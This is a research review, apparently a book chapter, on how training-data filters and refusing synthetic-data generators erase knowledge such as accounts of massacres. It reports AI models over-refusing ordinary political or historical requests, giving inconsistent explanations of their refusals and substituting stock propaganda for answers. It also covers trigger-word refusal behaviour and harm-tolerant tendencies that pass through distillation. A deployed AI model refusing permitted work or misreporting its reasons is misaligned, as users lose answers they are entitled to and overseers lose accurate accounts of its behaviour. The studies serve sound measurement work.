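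The same approach could help with history questions, although Fox and colleagues tested only clinical notes. A judge that is asked whether an account of a war is accurate may pass one that leaves out a massacre. The evaluator can instead list the facts a good answer needs and have the judge look for each one, as in the before-and-after check on rewrites. A person should write or review that list using the original source, because a model that avoids the subject may leave the massacre off the list too.

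### Building a test that can show the gap

At least part of the test should come from sources the pipeline never processed. A historian can write questions from library books and reference works, using the list of subjects that the operator drew up before looking at the losses. The pipeline's generator should not write or reword these questions, and its filter should not remove any. The operator can run the filter on a copy of the finished questions to see which it would have removed, then compare scores on those with scores on the rest.

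Questions from real users are another source of test data, but user ratings are a poor way to select them. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers clinicians' questions about patient records. Users rated only 1.6% of 74,729 interactions, and nurses gave ratings more often than resident doctors did. A random sample of all questions would represent the users better than a sample of the rated ones.

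The results should list blocked and refused questions separately because a benchmark's single refusal rate can combine the two, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Publishing the identifiers of blocked questions lets others rescore the test. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a 236-question test of literary analysis, publishes the identifiers of three questions for which filters blocked every version for one model.

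The operator should then break the scores down by subject. The figures below are invented.

| | War and massacre | Other history |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 400 |
| Correct | 45 | 340 |
| Wrong | 25 | 52 |
| Refused | 10 | 4 |
| Blocked | 20 | 4 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 64% | 87% |
| Possible accuracy on all questions | 45–75% | 85–87% |

Dropping the unanswered questions and pooling the rest would give a score of 83%. The breakdown shows that the model does worse on war and massacre even if every unanswered question is counted as correct.

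A lower score on one subject could mean that the model didn't learn enough about it or that the questions are harder. To find out, the operator can give the same questions to a model with different training data, or to people who know the period. If they do about equally well on both subjects, harder questions probably don't explain the gap.

A breakdown can also show that the filter, not the model's knowledge, is the problem. In *SeekerGym* (2026), which tests how well models gather information, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B covered Chinese history poorly. The provider's filter had blocked every step of the task for articles on three Chinese political figures, and 97.9% of its blocks were on Chinese history articles. Retraining would not fix that, but running the model without the provider's filter might.

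Even very low failure rates are worth breaking down by topic. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), only 95 of 37,500 requests ended in errors, but 70.5% of those errors concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

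## What controlled training experiments show about lost knowledge

A model may score low on questions about massacres because a filter removed the relevant text, but also because the model is small, its sources never covered the subject, or it refuses to give answers it has learned. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers train two models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and keep everything else the same.

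A model's refusal to answer is easy to mistake for ignorance. According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 92% of requests about subjects that are sensitive in China, yet it retained substantial knowledge of them, including several viewpoints. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models' stated answers to sensitive cultural questions with unstated answers that the researchers read from the models' internal probabilities. In 19 of 23 models with alignment training, the unstated answers were closer to data from real people. Base models, which have completed their main training on text but haven't been trained to act as assistants, give a clearer measure of knowledge because nobody has trained them to refuse.

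The filtered and unfiltered datasets also have to be the same size. Filtering removes text, and a model trained on less text may do worse at everything. The best experiments replace the removed text with other text, so that both models train on the same number of tokens.

### Toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early and large set of these comparisons, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored the documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were trained on data with the least toxic documents removed.

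The filter also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on all the text.

| Removed documents scoring above | Text left | All questions | Web | Biomedicine | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −1.1 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −2.4 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
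| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −1.4 |

Biomedical scores fell by 3.0% when the filter removed only 5% of the text, perhaps because medical and abusive pages both use words for anatomy. But small changes may be noise, since the mildest filter, which removed 2% of the text, changed scores on the seven groups of questions by between −1.0% and +1.7%.

Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models also had less text to learn from. But that can't explain everything, because removing the 27% of documents that a classifier rated lowest for quality raised the average by 1.2%. Part of the explanation may be that good writing often scores high for toxicity. Among the sources in the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also scored high for quality. Training without them lowered the average by 2.7%.

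In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and mixed in posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on each mixture.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only the numbers a model computes as it reads. Probes on the model trained on the most 4chan text were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them reached high accuracy.

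Li and colleagues explain this with geometry. A network represents each feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal space. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares its direction with another. The toy model had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, so at least one pair overlapped by 0.43 or more. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples.

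Entanglement, the overlap between toxicity and other features inside a model, makes the model harder to correct later. Activation steering, for example, pushes the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it generates text, which also shifts any overlapping features. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. With steering, adding 4chan text up to a point made models less toxic than the one trained on none. This is consistent with Maini and colleagues' result, in which a model trained on only the safest pages gave more harmful answers after further training than the unfiltered model did.

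### Removing one field of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) targeted a much narrower subject, biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They measured knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover closely related material.

A language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set from one model's training data. For another model, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To keep the token count equal, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text.

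Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored at about chance on a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no net loss.

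Those general tests may be too broad to show what the model lost through filtering. In the final training stage, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 4.96%. Nearly half of the text the stricter filter removed at that stage was therefore classified as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and university biology separately, but they claim no loss only for abilities outside biology. They also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

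The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could fill a similar gap in a model's knowledge of history, provided that somebody knows to look.

Without such help, the models still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. Recovering it took more than ten times as much training on the subject as it took to undo the safeguards that developers usually add to finished models.

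O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the knowledge with falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with subtle or sweeping errors, then added these versions to the final training stage. This suppressed the knowledge no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the rewrites made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess, and that unrelated errors in separate documents didn't produce a coherent false belief. A generator that always turns killings into "losses" is more consistent than those errors, so the result doesn't show that softened rewrites are harmless.

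### Filtering single tokens

A document filter may throw out a whole memoir because of one passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered only the tokens about an unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and treated biology as related knowledge to preserve. A small classifier scored every token in the training text. The researchers either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

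The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering with placeholders, they predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, they did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had less effect on smaller models.

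The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their answers seldom acknowledged ignorance and tended to be confident nonsense, such as the statement that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". An operator who only counts how often a model declines to answer or expresses doubt would miss these gaps.

Biology scores fell slightly, while other sciences and the humanities held up. But stricter filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, lowered performance in every area.

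Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained on text with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on data from which whole documents had been removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

All the filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that has read little about war might similarly recognise the subject but struggle to distinguish a historian's question from a request for help with an attack, though Rathi and Radford did not test anything like this.

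Like rewriting, token filtering leaves the number of documents unchanged, so a count of documents would miss the loss.

These experiments try to remove nearly all of a subject, whereas accidental losses are usually partial. For example, Gemini's filters blocked about a fifth of the sentences in Osman Agha's memoir. Partial removal probably does much less damage. When Rathi and Radford randomly mislabeled a share of the tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, because enough medical text got through for the models to learn from. A well-documented war could therefore lose a fifth of its coverage with little effect on what a model knows about it, but a detail that appears in only one memoir could be lost entirely if the filter blocks it.

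### Why small models can hide the damage

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on data with viral proteins removed. Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the filter could use those labels, whereas in text a classifier has to estimate which passages belong to a subject. The models learn to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a language model fills in missing words. They ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all trained for the same number of steps and tokens.

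In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, with a maximum of 1. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

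The gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models kept improving on viral proteins while the filtered ones improved much less. The filter had no significant effect on this test in models with up to 150 million parameters. An operator who tests a filter on a small model to save money could wrongly conclude that it does no harm.

The filtered models lost little or no performance on non-viral proteins. The largest one scored 0.6 percentage points higher on them in a test of how proteins fold.

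The loss on viral proteins varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, the average mutation score fell by 0.124, but it fell by 0.342 for retroviruses and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Models tended to lose the most on the families they would otherwise have handled best.

Training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, though it slightly worsened performance on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Keeping the removed documents is therefore likely to matter more than the cost of further training for an operator who wants to repair an accidental gap.

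### Facts and tendencies

Filters removed biological and medical knowledge without much harm elsewhere, but filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on whether the filter targets facts or tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

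Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for why filtering helped with refusals for medicine but not for toxicity. A model that never learned medicine can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. But toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so unfamiliarity is a poor indicator of what to refuse.

Tendencies are also hard to filter out of image models. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on datasets with no images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe images. Further training on only safe images made the models produce more unsafe ones.

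Filters can weaken a model's general tendencies. Longpre and colleagues' filters reduced toxic output, and *Alignment Pretraining* found that removing text about AI lowered the rate at which models chose misaligned behaviour. Adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the main training text, had a much larger effect. A more cautious version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is that filtering can remove precise facts but only weaken general tendencies, and that adding text may change a tendency more than removing text does. No experiment has yet compared facts and tendencies within one set of models while holding the amount of removed text constant.

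A filter could remove the village's name, the date and the commander from the record of the soldier's war, because few documents contain these facts. Thousands of softened rewrites about other wars could also teach a model to describe killings without naming the killers. Restoring the memoir might bring back the facts but would do little about this habit.

### When other copies survive

How much knowledge a model loses also depends on whether the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages. This cut 8% of the tokens from a large educational web corpus. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with and without those sites.

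The average score on ten general tests was 42.5% with the sites, 42.8% without them, and 42.6% when 1,158 news publishers were also removed. But the model trained without the sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead it.

Medicine was the only specialised field with a consistent loss. Fan and colleagues took models trained without the excluded sites and added the medical sites back for the last stage of training. In a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, this raised the score on one medical test from 61.4% to 63.0% and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a model trained on only 100 billion tokens, the first score fell slightly and the second barely rose. As with the protein models, the loss might not have shown up in a small training run.

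The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained without the excluded sites answered 27.5% correctly, and the model trained with them answered 28.9% correctly. Fan and colleagues describe this as a loss of specific knowledge. The evidence for such a loss is weak, because with 1,000 questions each score has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points.

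Republished articles help explain why so little knowledge disappeared. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of at least 50 consecutive tokens with the newspaper. After the removal, 0.267% still did, or three quarters of the original share. A safety filter would probably leave fewer copies, because a filter that rejects a description of a massacre is likely to reject it wherever it appears, while an opt-out removes only one site's version of a story.

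The table orders the experiments by how well they isolate the effect of the missing text, with the best first.

| Experiment | How the researchers chose the text | Amount of training text | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues | Labels in a protein database | Equal | Proteins may differ from prose |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Word list, partly checked by a classifier | Equal | The list also caught much harmless biology |
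| Fan and colleagues | Publishers' requests | Equal | The sites differ in quality as well as subject |
| Rathi and Radford | Classifier score for each token | Filtered models learn from fewer tokens | The classifier makes mistakes |
| Li and colleagues | One forum's posts | Rises with the toxic share | 4chan differs from C4 in more than toxicity |
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxicity score for each document | Falls with stricter filtering | Less text could explain some of the loss |

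### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Without a matching model for comparison, people can only guess whether a released model's weaknesses come from its training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o.

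Both models did poorly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The larger one answered 16.8% of them correctly and the smaller one 6.7%, compared with 23.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Both were also more likely than o4-mini to give a wrong answer.

Goedecke reports in the blog post *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* that OpenAI's models know a lot about science but little about popular culture. He conjectures that OpenAI trained them on heavily filtered or synthetic text, as Microsoft had done with its Phi models. One clue is that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work on Phi, had moved to OpenAI. Another is OpenAI's motive. A company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and controlled training text makes embarrassing output less likely. Goedecke works for a Microsoft subsidiary but writes that he has no inside knowledge.

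OpenAI attributes the low scores to size, because smaller models know less about the world. Its figures partly support this. The gpt-oss model with 117 billion parameters answered two and a half times as many questions correctly as the one with 21 billion, though OpenAI describes the same training data for both. OpenAI also chose text focused on science, technology and code, which could mean the models saw little about popular culture even without a safety filter.

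The disclosed filter probably didn't cause the SimpleQA scores. It mainly targeted weapons knowledge, and the larger model did nearly as well as OpenAI's o3 on a test of health conversations, even though health is much closer to the filtered subject than popular culture is. Undisclosed filtering or synthetic training could still have contributed. The case shows only that a model can do well on science and health while knowing few miscellaneous facts.

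### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests what happens when a generator refuses. To do that, researchers would train one model on text from a generator that refuses some requests and a matching model on text from a less restricted generator, then ask both about the refused subjects. No such experiment appears to have been published.

A few studies come close to testing whether knowledge that a generator withholds is lost to later models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suppressed a teacher model's knowledge of Korean or of some arithmetic operations, trained a new student model on the teacher's outputs (distillation), and compared the student with a model trained on filtered data. According to Rathi and Radford, such a student can match a model that never saw the unwanted text, so knowledge that a teacher doesn't express may fail to reach its student. But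 the study suppressed the teacher's knowledge itself, whereas a generator that refuses to answer usually still has the knowledge and may reveal parts of it in other answers.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares generators for pretraining data. According to the paper, the researchers did not filter for or against any topic, and the source data kept the same mix of content as the web corpus it came from. This describes the generators' input, and the mix in their output could still differ if a generator refused some passages.

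Jiang and colleagues trained models on raw, redacted and rewritten versions of the same company descriptions, but the changes followed an instruction to remove private details. *AFCS* (2026) identifies details that generators tend to omit when they rewrite a passage, for reasons unrelated to safety, such as table rows and exact dates. It then tests, through further training, whether covering individual facts explicitly improves a model. A study of refusals would have to account for these ordinary omissions.

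A good design would use two versions of the same generator, one with refusal training and one with as little as possible, so that age, size and general ability couldn't explain the result. Both would rewrite the same seeds with the same instructions. Three models would then train on equal amounts of text:

- one on the refusing generator's output;
- one on the less restricted generator's output;
- one on the less restricted generator's output, minus every passage that the refusing generator declined.

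If the first and third models did equally badly on the refused subjects, missing passages would explain the loss. If the first did worse than the third, the refusing generator must also have changed the passages it did rewrite. The researchers would need to test the models before any assistant training. They would also need to check separately for refusals the models had copied from the generator, because these would otherwise look like lost knowledge.

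The test would also need about 380 questions on the refused subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%, if researchers treated the two models' answers as independent samples. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would require about 1,500 questions. Researchers should add questions on related harmless subjects, such as the same war's battles and treaties, and train each model more than once, because two runs on identical data can differ.

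## How refusals and omissions pass to later models

If a generator refuses to write about a massacre, a model trained on its output may learn to refuse too, because the dataset contains refusals to imitate. If the operator deletes the refusals and has nothing to replace them with, the later model may instead have no training text about the massacre.

A user who asks about the massacre gets no useful answer whether the model refuses or lacks the facts, but the fixes differ. If the model has learned the facts, a developer can use examples of good answers to train it to stop refusing. If its training data left the subject out, it needs new text, and until then it may make up an answer instead of declining. The models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text tended to answer medical questions with confident nonsense.

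### Refusals in base models

A later model may refuse requests even if the pipeline didn't pass on refusals, because base models also refuse. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave three base models 100 harmful requests, each formatted as an exchange between a user and an assistant. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They refused 48% of the requests on average, while their assistant versions refused 90%.

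One explanation for these refusals is chatbot text on the web. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its replies online, and later models trained on them. Qwen's and Gemma's refusals sounded like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though all of its web text predates ChatGPT, so a model can learn to refuse without such text. ChatGPT's replies may still have influenced the style of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals. LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, and it often replied that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help.

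Synthetic data is another possible explanation. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen2's pretraining data, which also included examples of instructions and answers. It may have done the same for Qwen 1.5, but nobody outside the company knows. LLaMA 1 is again evidence against this as a general explanation, because it seems to have learned only from ordinary text.

The refusals could also come from filtered pretraining data. Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's data, and if a filter deletes conversations in which someone agrees to a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of what is left. LLaMA 1 had no known filter of this kind. A further check used Pythia 12B, which learned from the Pile, a dataset whose makers mostly documented toxic language instead of removing it. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests, so refusals don't require a safety filter either,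 although one may raise the rate.

A simpler explanation fits all four models. People often turn down requests in ordinary writing, and a base model produces plausible continuations of text, so it may produce a refusal when the text shows an assistant receiving a harmful request. Pythia refused every harmful request once the prompt described the assistant as helpful and polite, though many of the refusals were claims of inability. The other three explanations could each add to this tendency.

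The experiment was small and identified refusals by their opening phrases. Base models' replies can also change a lot with minor changes to the prompt. To find out whether a pipeline taught a model to refuse, an operator should therefore give the same prompts to a matching model trained without the pipeline's output, and attribute only the difference in refusals to the pipeline.

### Censored answers from DeepSeek R1

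DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 avoids many political questions about China, even when it runs on a user's own computer with no moderation software. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful.

Of R1's censored replies, 2.7% were refusals and 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. A refusal classifier would probably miss these statements, so a dataset generated with R1 could contain many of them even if the classifier found few refusals.

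R1 still contained much of the information it withheld. When Naseh and colleagues prompted it to begin its response with its usual reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the questions.

DeepSeek had also trained six smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, and these inherited almost none of the censorship. They censored 0.15% to 0.30% of the same questions, or at most 30 of the 10,030. Most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a few censored answers may have been left in the training data. The test counted refusals and stock statements, so it doesn't show how accurate or complete the other answers were. The smaller models were also versions of Qwen and Llama, whose own pretraining data already included text about China. A model trained from scratch on R1's output wouldn't have that knowledge.

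Naseh and colleagues then tested how many censored answers it takes to teach the behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan, and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. It gave censored answers to 82% of them after training with 10 stock answers, and to 95.5% after training with 30. When 10 identical refusals replaced the stock answers, the rate was 98.5%.

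The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects related to China, and this effect grew with the number of added answers. The model also increasingly answered science questions without showing any reasoning.

Mathematics scores changed little, and Naseh and colleagues describe performance as largely unaffected. On the 500-problem MATH 500 test, the model trained without censored answers scored 84.6% and the one trained with 30 censored answers scored 81.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. All six models trained with censored answers scored lower than the one trained without them, but that one model's score may have been high by chance. On a harder test with 30 problems, scores moved by one or two problems in either direction. An operator who checks only mathematics scores would have no reason to suspect that the model now avoids the topic of Taiwan.

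Thirty answers made up about 3% of this dataset, and the model trained on each one five times. The same number scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens would probably have no noticeable effect. The result matters most for the small, carefully chosen datasets that developers use late in training, where a few dozen missed refusals can noticeably affect the model.

### When the training text contains no refusals

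Deleting every refusal removes the examples a later model could copy, but some of the generator's behaviour can still pass to that model. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same reasoning and knowledge questions, then trained smaller student models on the correct answers. The training text contained no harmful requests or refusals.

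The students nonetheless moved towards their teacher's attitude. In one test, a model acting as a manager had to choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

Several controls suggest that the teacher's attitude caused the difference:

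- A teacher that had similar training without the safety content was about as cautious as the original model.
- Students of the unmodified teacher mostly fell between the other two groups.
- Ignoring the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Ignoring the same number of random tokens did not shrink it.

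The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the teachers' answers, so rephrasing a generator's output doesn't reliably remove its influence. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost no difference between those teachers.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on two tests of whether students refuse harmful requests. This is only weak evidence that refusal can't spread in the same way, because the two teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests.

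In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse prompts containing certain trigger words and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused nearly all prompts with a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused 1.72% of such prompts, compared with 2.19% for models without this training, so the students did not pick up the behaviour.

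The result changed when students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the text. On average, these students refused 20.5% of prompts with a trigger, and 85.5% in the most extreme case, although they had seen no examples of triggered refusal. Operators who train on a teacher's probabilities should test the resulting model for refusals even if the training text contains none.

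Refusal training resembles a trigger in that a model shows the behaviour only when certain subjects come up, so the result gives some support to the common practice of deleting refusals from generated text. But real refusal training covers many subjects and may make a model more cautious in general, which is closer to what Tang and Yen studied. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their tests only once.

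In one set of experiments, knowledge passed through ordinary text more easily than triggered refusal did. A teacher model was trained on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and then answered unrelated questions. A small Qwen model trained on those answers improved from 50.0% to 57.3% on separate questions from the test, but scored 49.2% when its teacher had not had the extra training. Even training on number sequences written by the teacher raised the score to 56.3%. Gemma models gained almost nothing, perhaps because they already scored well.

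This result gives operators little reason to rely on text about something else to carry a refused subject to a later model. The gains were modest, the teacher and student came from the same model family, and a multiple-choice score doesn't show that a student has learned a particular name or date.

### Government restrictions and chatbots

In July 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbots might be spreading government restrictions on speech, in a story ABC News ran as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The story covered *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, researchers questioned 10 models from six companies, in English and from Australia, about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities,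 and five do not.

When the researchers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers had switched off the cloud services' adjustable filters, so most of these refusals came from the models themselves. When asked for a political opinion, the models refused 41% of requests in both groups.

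In the study, the Oversight Board examined only the models' replies and writes that it cannot determine what caused the refusals. The cause could be biased training text, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. The models' own explanations don't establish the cause either. Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not make protest flyers about any political leader, yet it made one about Donald Trump in all five attempts.

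Taiwan is an exception. It has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's own laws can't explain this difference. The model may have learned to treat the subject itself as sensitive, though the study can't show where it learned this. Anyone citing the Taiwan results for other models should be careful, because the table seems to list some under the wrong names. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, but the text reports a rate of zero.

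*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about training data, but it concerns favourable answers rather than refusals. The researchers found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of this text in the dataset.

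Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect. According to ABC News, the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

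The experiment shows that training a model on text that repeats one version of events can change its answers without teaching it to refuse. A pipeline that softens accounts of massacres could have a similar effect, since its rewrites also repeat one version, but the experiment did not test this.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Many pipelines use models that themselves learned from generated text, so a loss can recur. Suppose each round replaces the whole dataset with a rewritten version of the previous one, and a subject's relative retention stays at *r*. Each round multiplies the subject's odds, meaning its amount of text divided by the amount of everything else, by *r*:

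odds after k rounds = rᵏ × starting odds

In the worked example on wartime sexual violence, the subject starts at 2% of the data (odds of 2 to 98), and *r* is 0.54. Its share falls to 1.1% after one round, 0.6% after two and 0.3% after three. Even with a milder loss, where *r* is 0.9, the odds halve in about seven rounds.

In practice, *r* changes from round to round. The first round of the worked example kept 96 of 120 court reports but only 9 of 80 first-person testimonies. If each kind of text passes at the same rate in the second round, about 77 reports and one testimony will remain. The subject's relative retention rises from 0.54 to 0.76 because most of the texts entering the second round are court reports, which pass more easily. An operator who looked only at that figure would think the pipeline had improved, even though almost all the testimonies were gone.

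Relative retention can also fall. A generator trained on a dataset that contains refusals may refuse more often than the previous one. It may also know less about the subject and write about it more vaguely.

### What keeping the original text changes

An operator can slow or stop this decline by keeping original text. The table continues the example with *r* fixed at 0.54 and shows the subject's share of the dataset under five ways of building each new round.

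| How the operator builds each new dataset | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the previous dataset and discards it | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| Same, but a tenth of each dataset is original text | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Same, but half of each dataset is original text | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Keeps everything and adds an equal-sized rewritten batch each round | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Returns to the original text and rewrites it afresh each time | 1.1% | 1.1% |

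If a fixed fraction *m* of every dataset is original text, the subject's share settles at a minimum instead of falling to zero. For a rare subject, that minimum is approximately

starting share × m ÷ (1 − (1 − m) × r)

With half the text original, this gives 2% × 0.5 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4%. With a tenth original, it gives only 0.4%, so a small sample of original text keeps the subject from disappearing but does not prevent most of the loss.

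If the operator keeps all the earlier data and adds each new batch to it, the subject's share of the dataset still falls, though much more slowly than if the operator discarded the earlier data. The original text stays in the dataset but makes up a smaller fraction with every batch, and each new batch repeats the filter's bias. Rewriting the original text afresh each round limits the loss to that of a single round, and requires only that the operator keep it.

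Content can also disappear by chance over repeated rounds of training, even without a safety filter. Suppose three of 100,000 documents name a village. Each round, a model writes 100,000 new documents, and the chance that each one names the village equals the share that named it in the previous round. The name has about a 5% chance of disappearing in the first round, 39% by the fifth and 60% by the tenth. Once no document contains it, later rounds can't bring it back. Model collapse, the decline of models that train repeatedly on model output, begins with losses of rare content like this.

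Keeping all the original documents prevents this kind of loss, because the three that name the village stay in the dataset. A model may still not learn the name, since three documents may be too few among a growing number of others.

Chance hardly affects a subject with 2,000 documents, whose count would typically vary by about 2% in a round, but a filter with an *r* of 0.54 cuts that subject's odds nearly in half. Chance is a much greater danger to details that appear in only a few documents. Operators should therefore suspect repeated sampling first when rare details disappear evenly across all subjects, while a drop in a well-documented subject suggests a filter or a generator that refuses.

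This all depends on knowing which text is original. A new web crawl isn't a safe substitute for stored seeds, because some of its pages may be rewrites from an earlier round. If those pages are counted as original, the minimum share in the formula falls too, because the text counted as original is already missing some material on the subject.

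## Finding gaps from outside, without the pipeline's records

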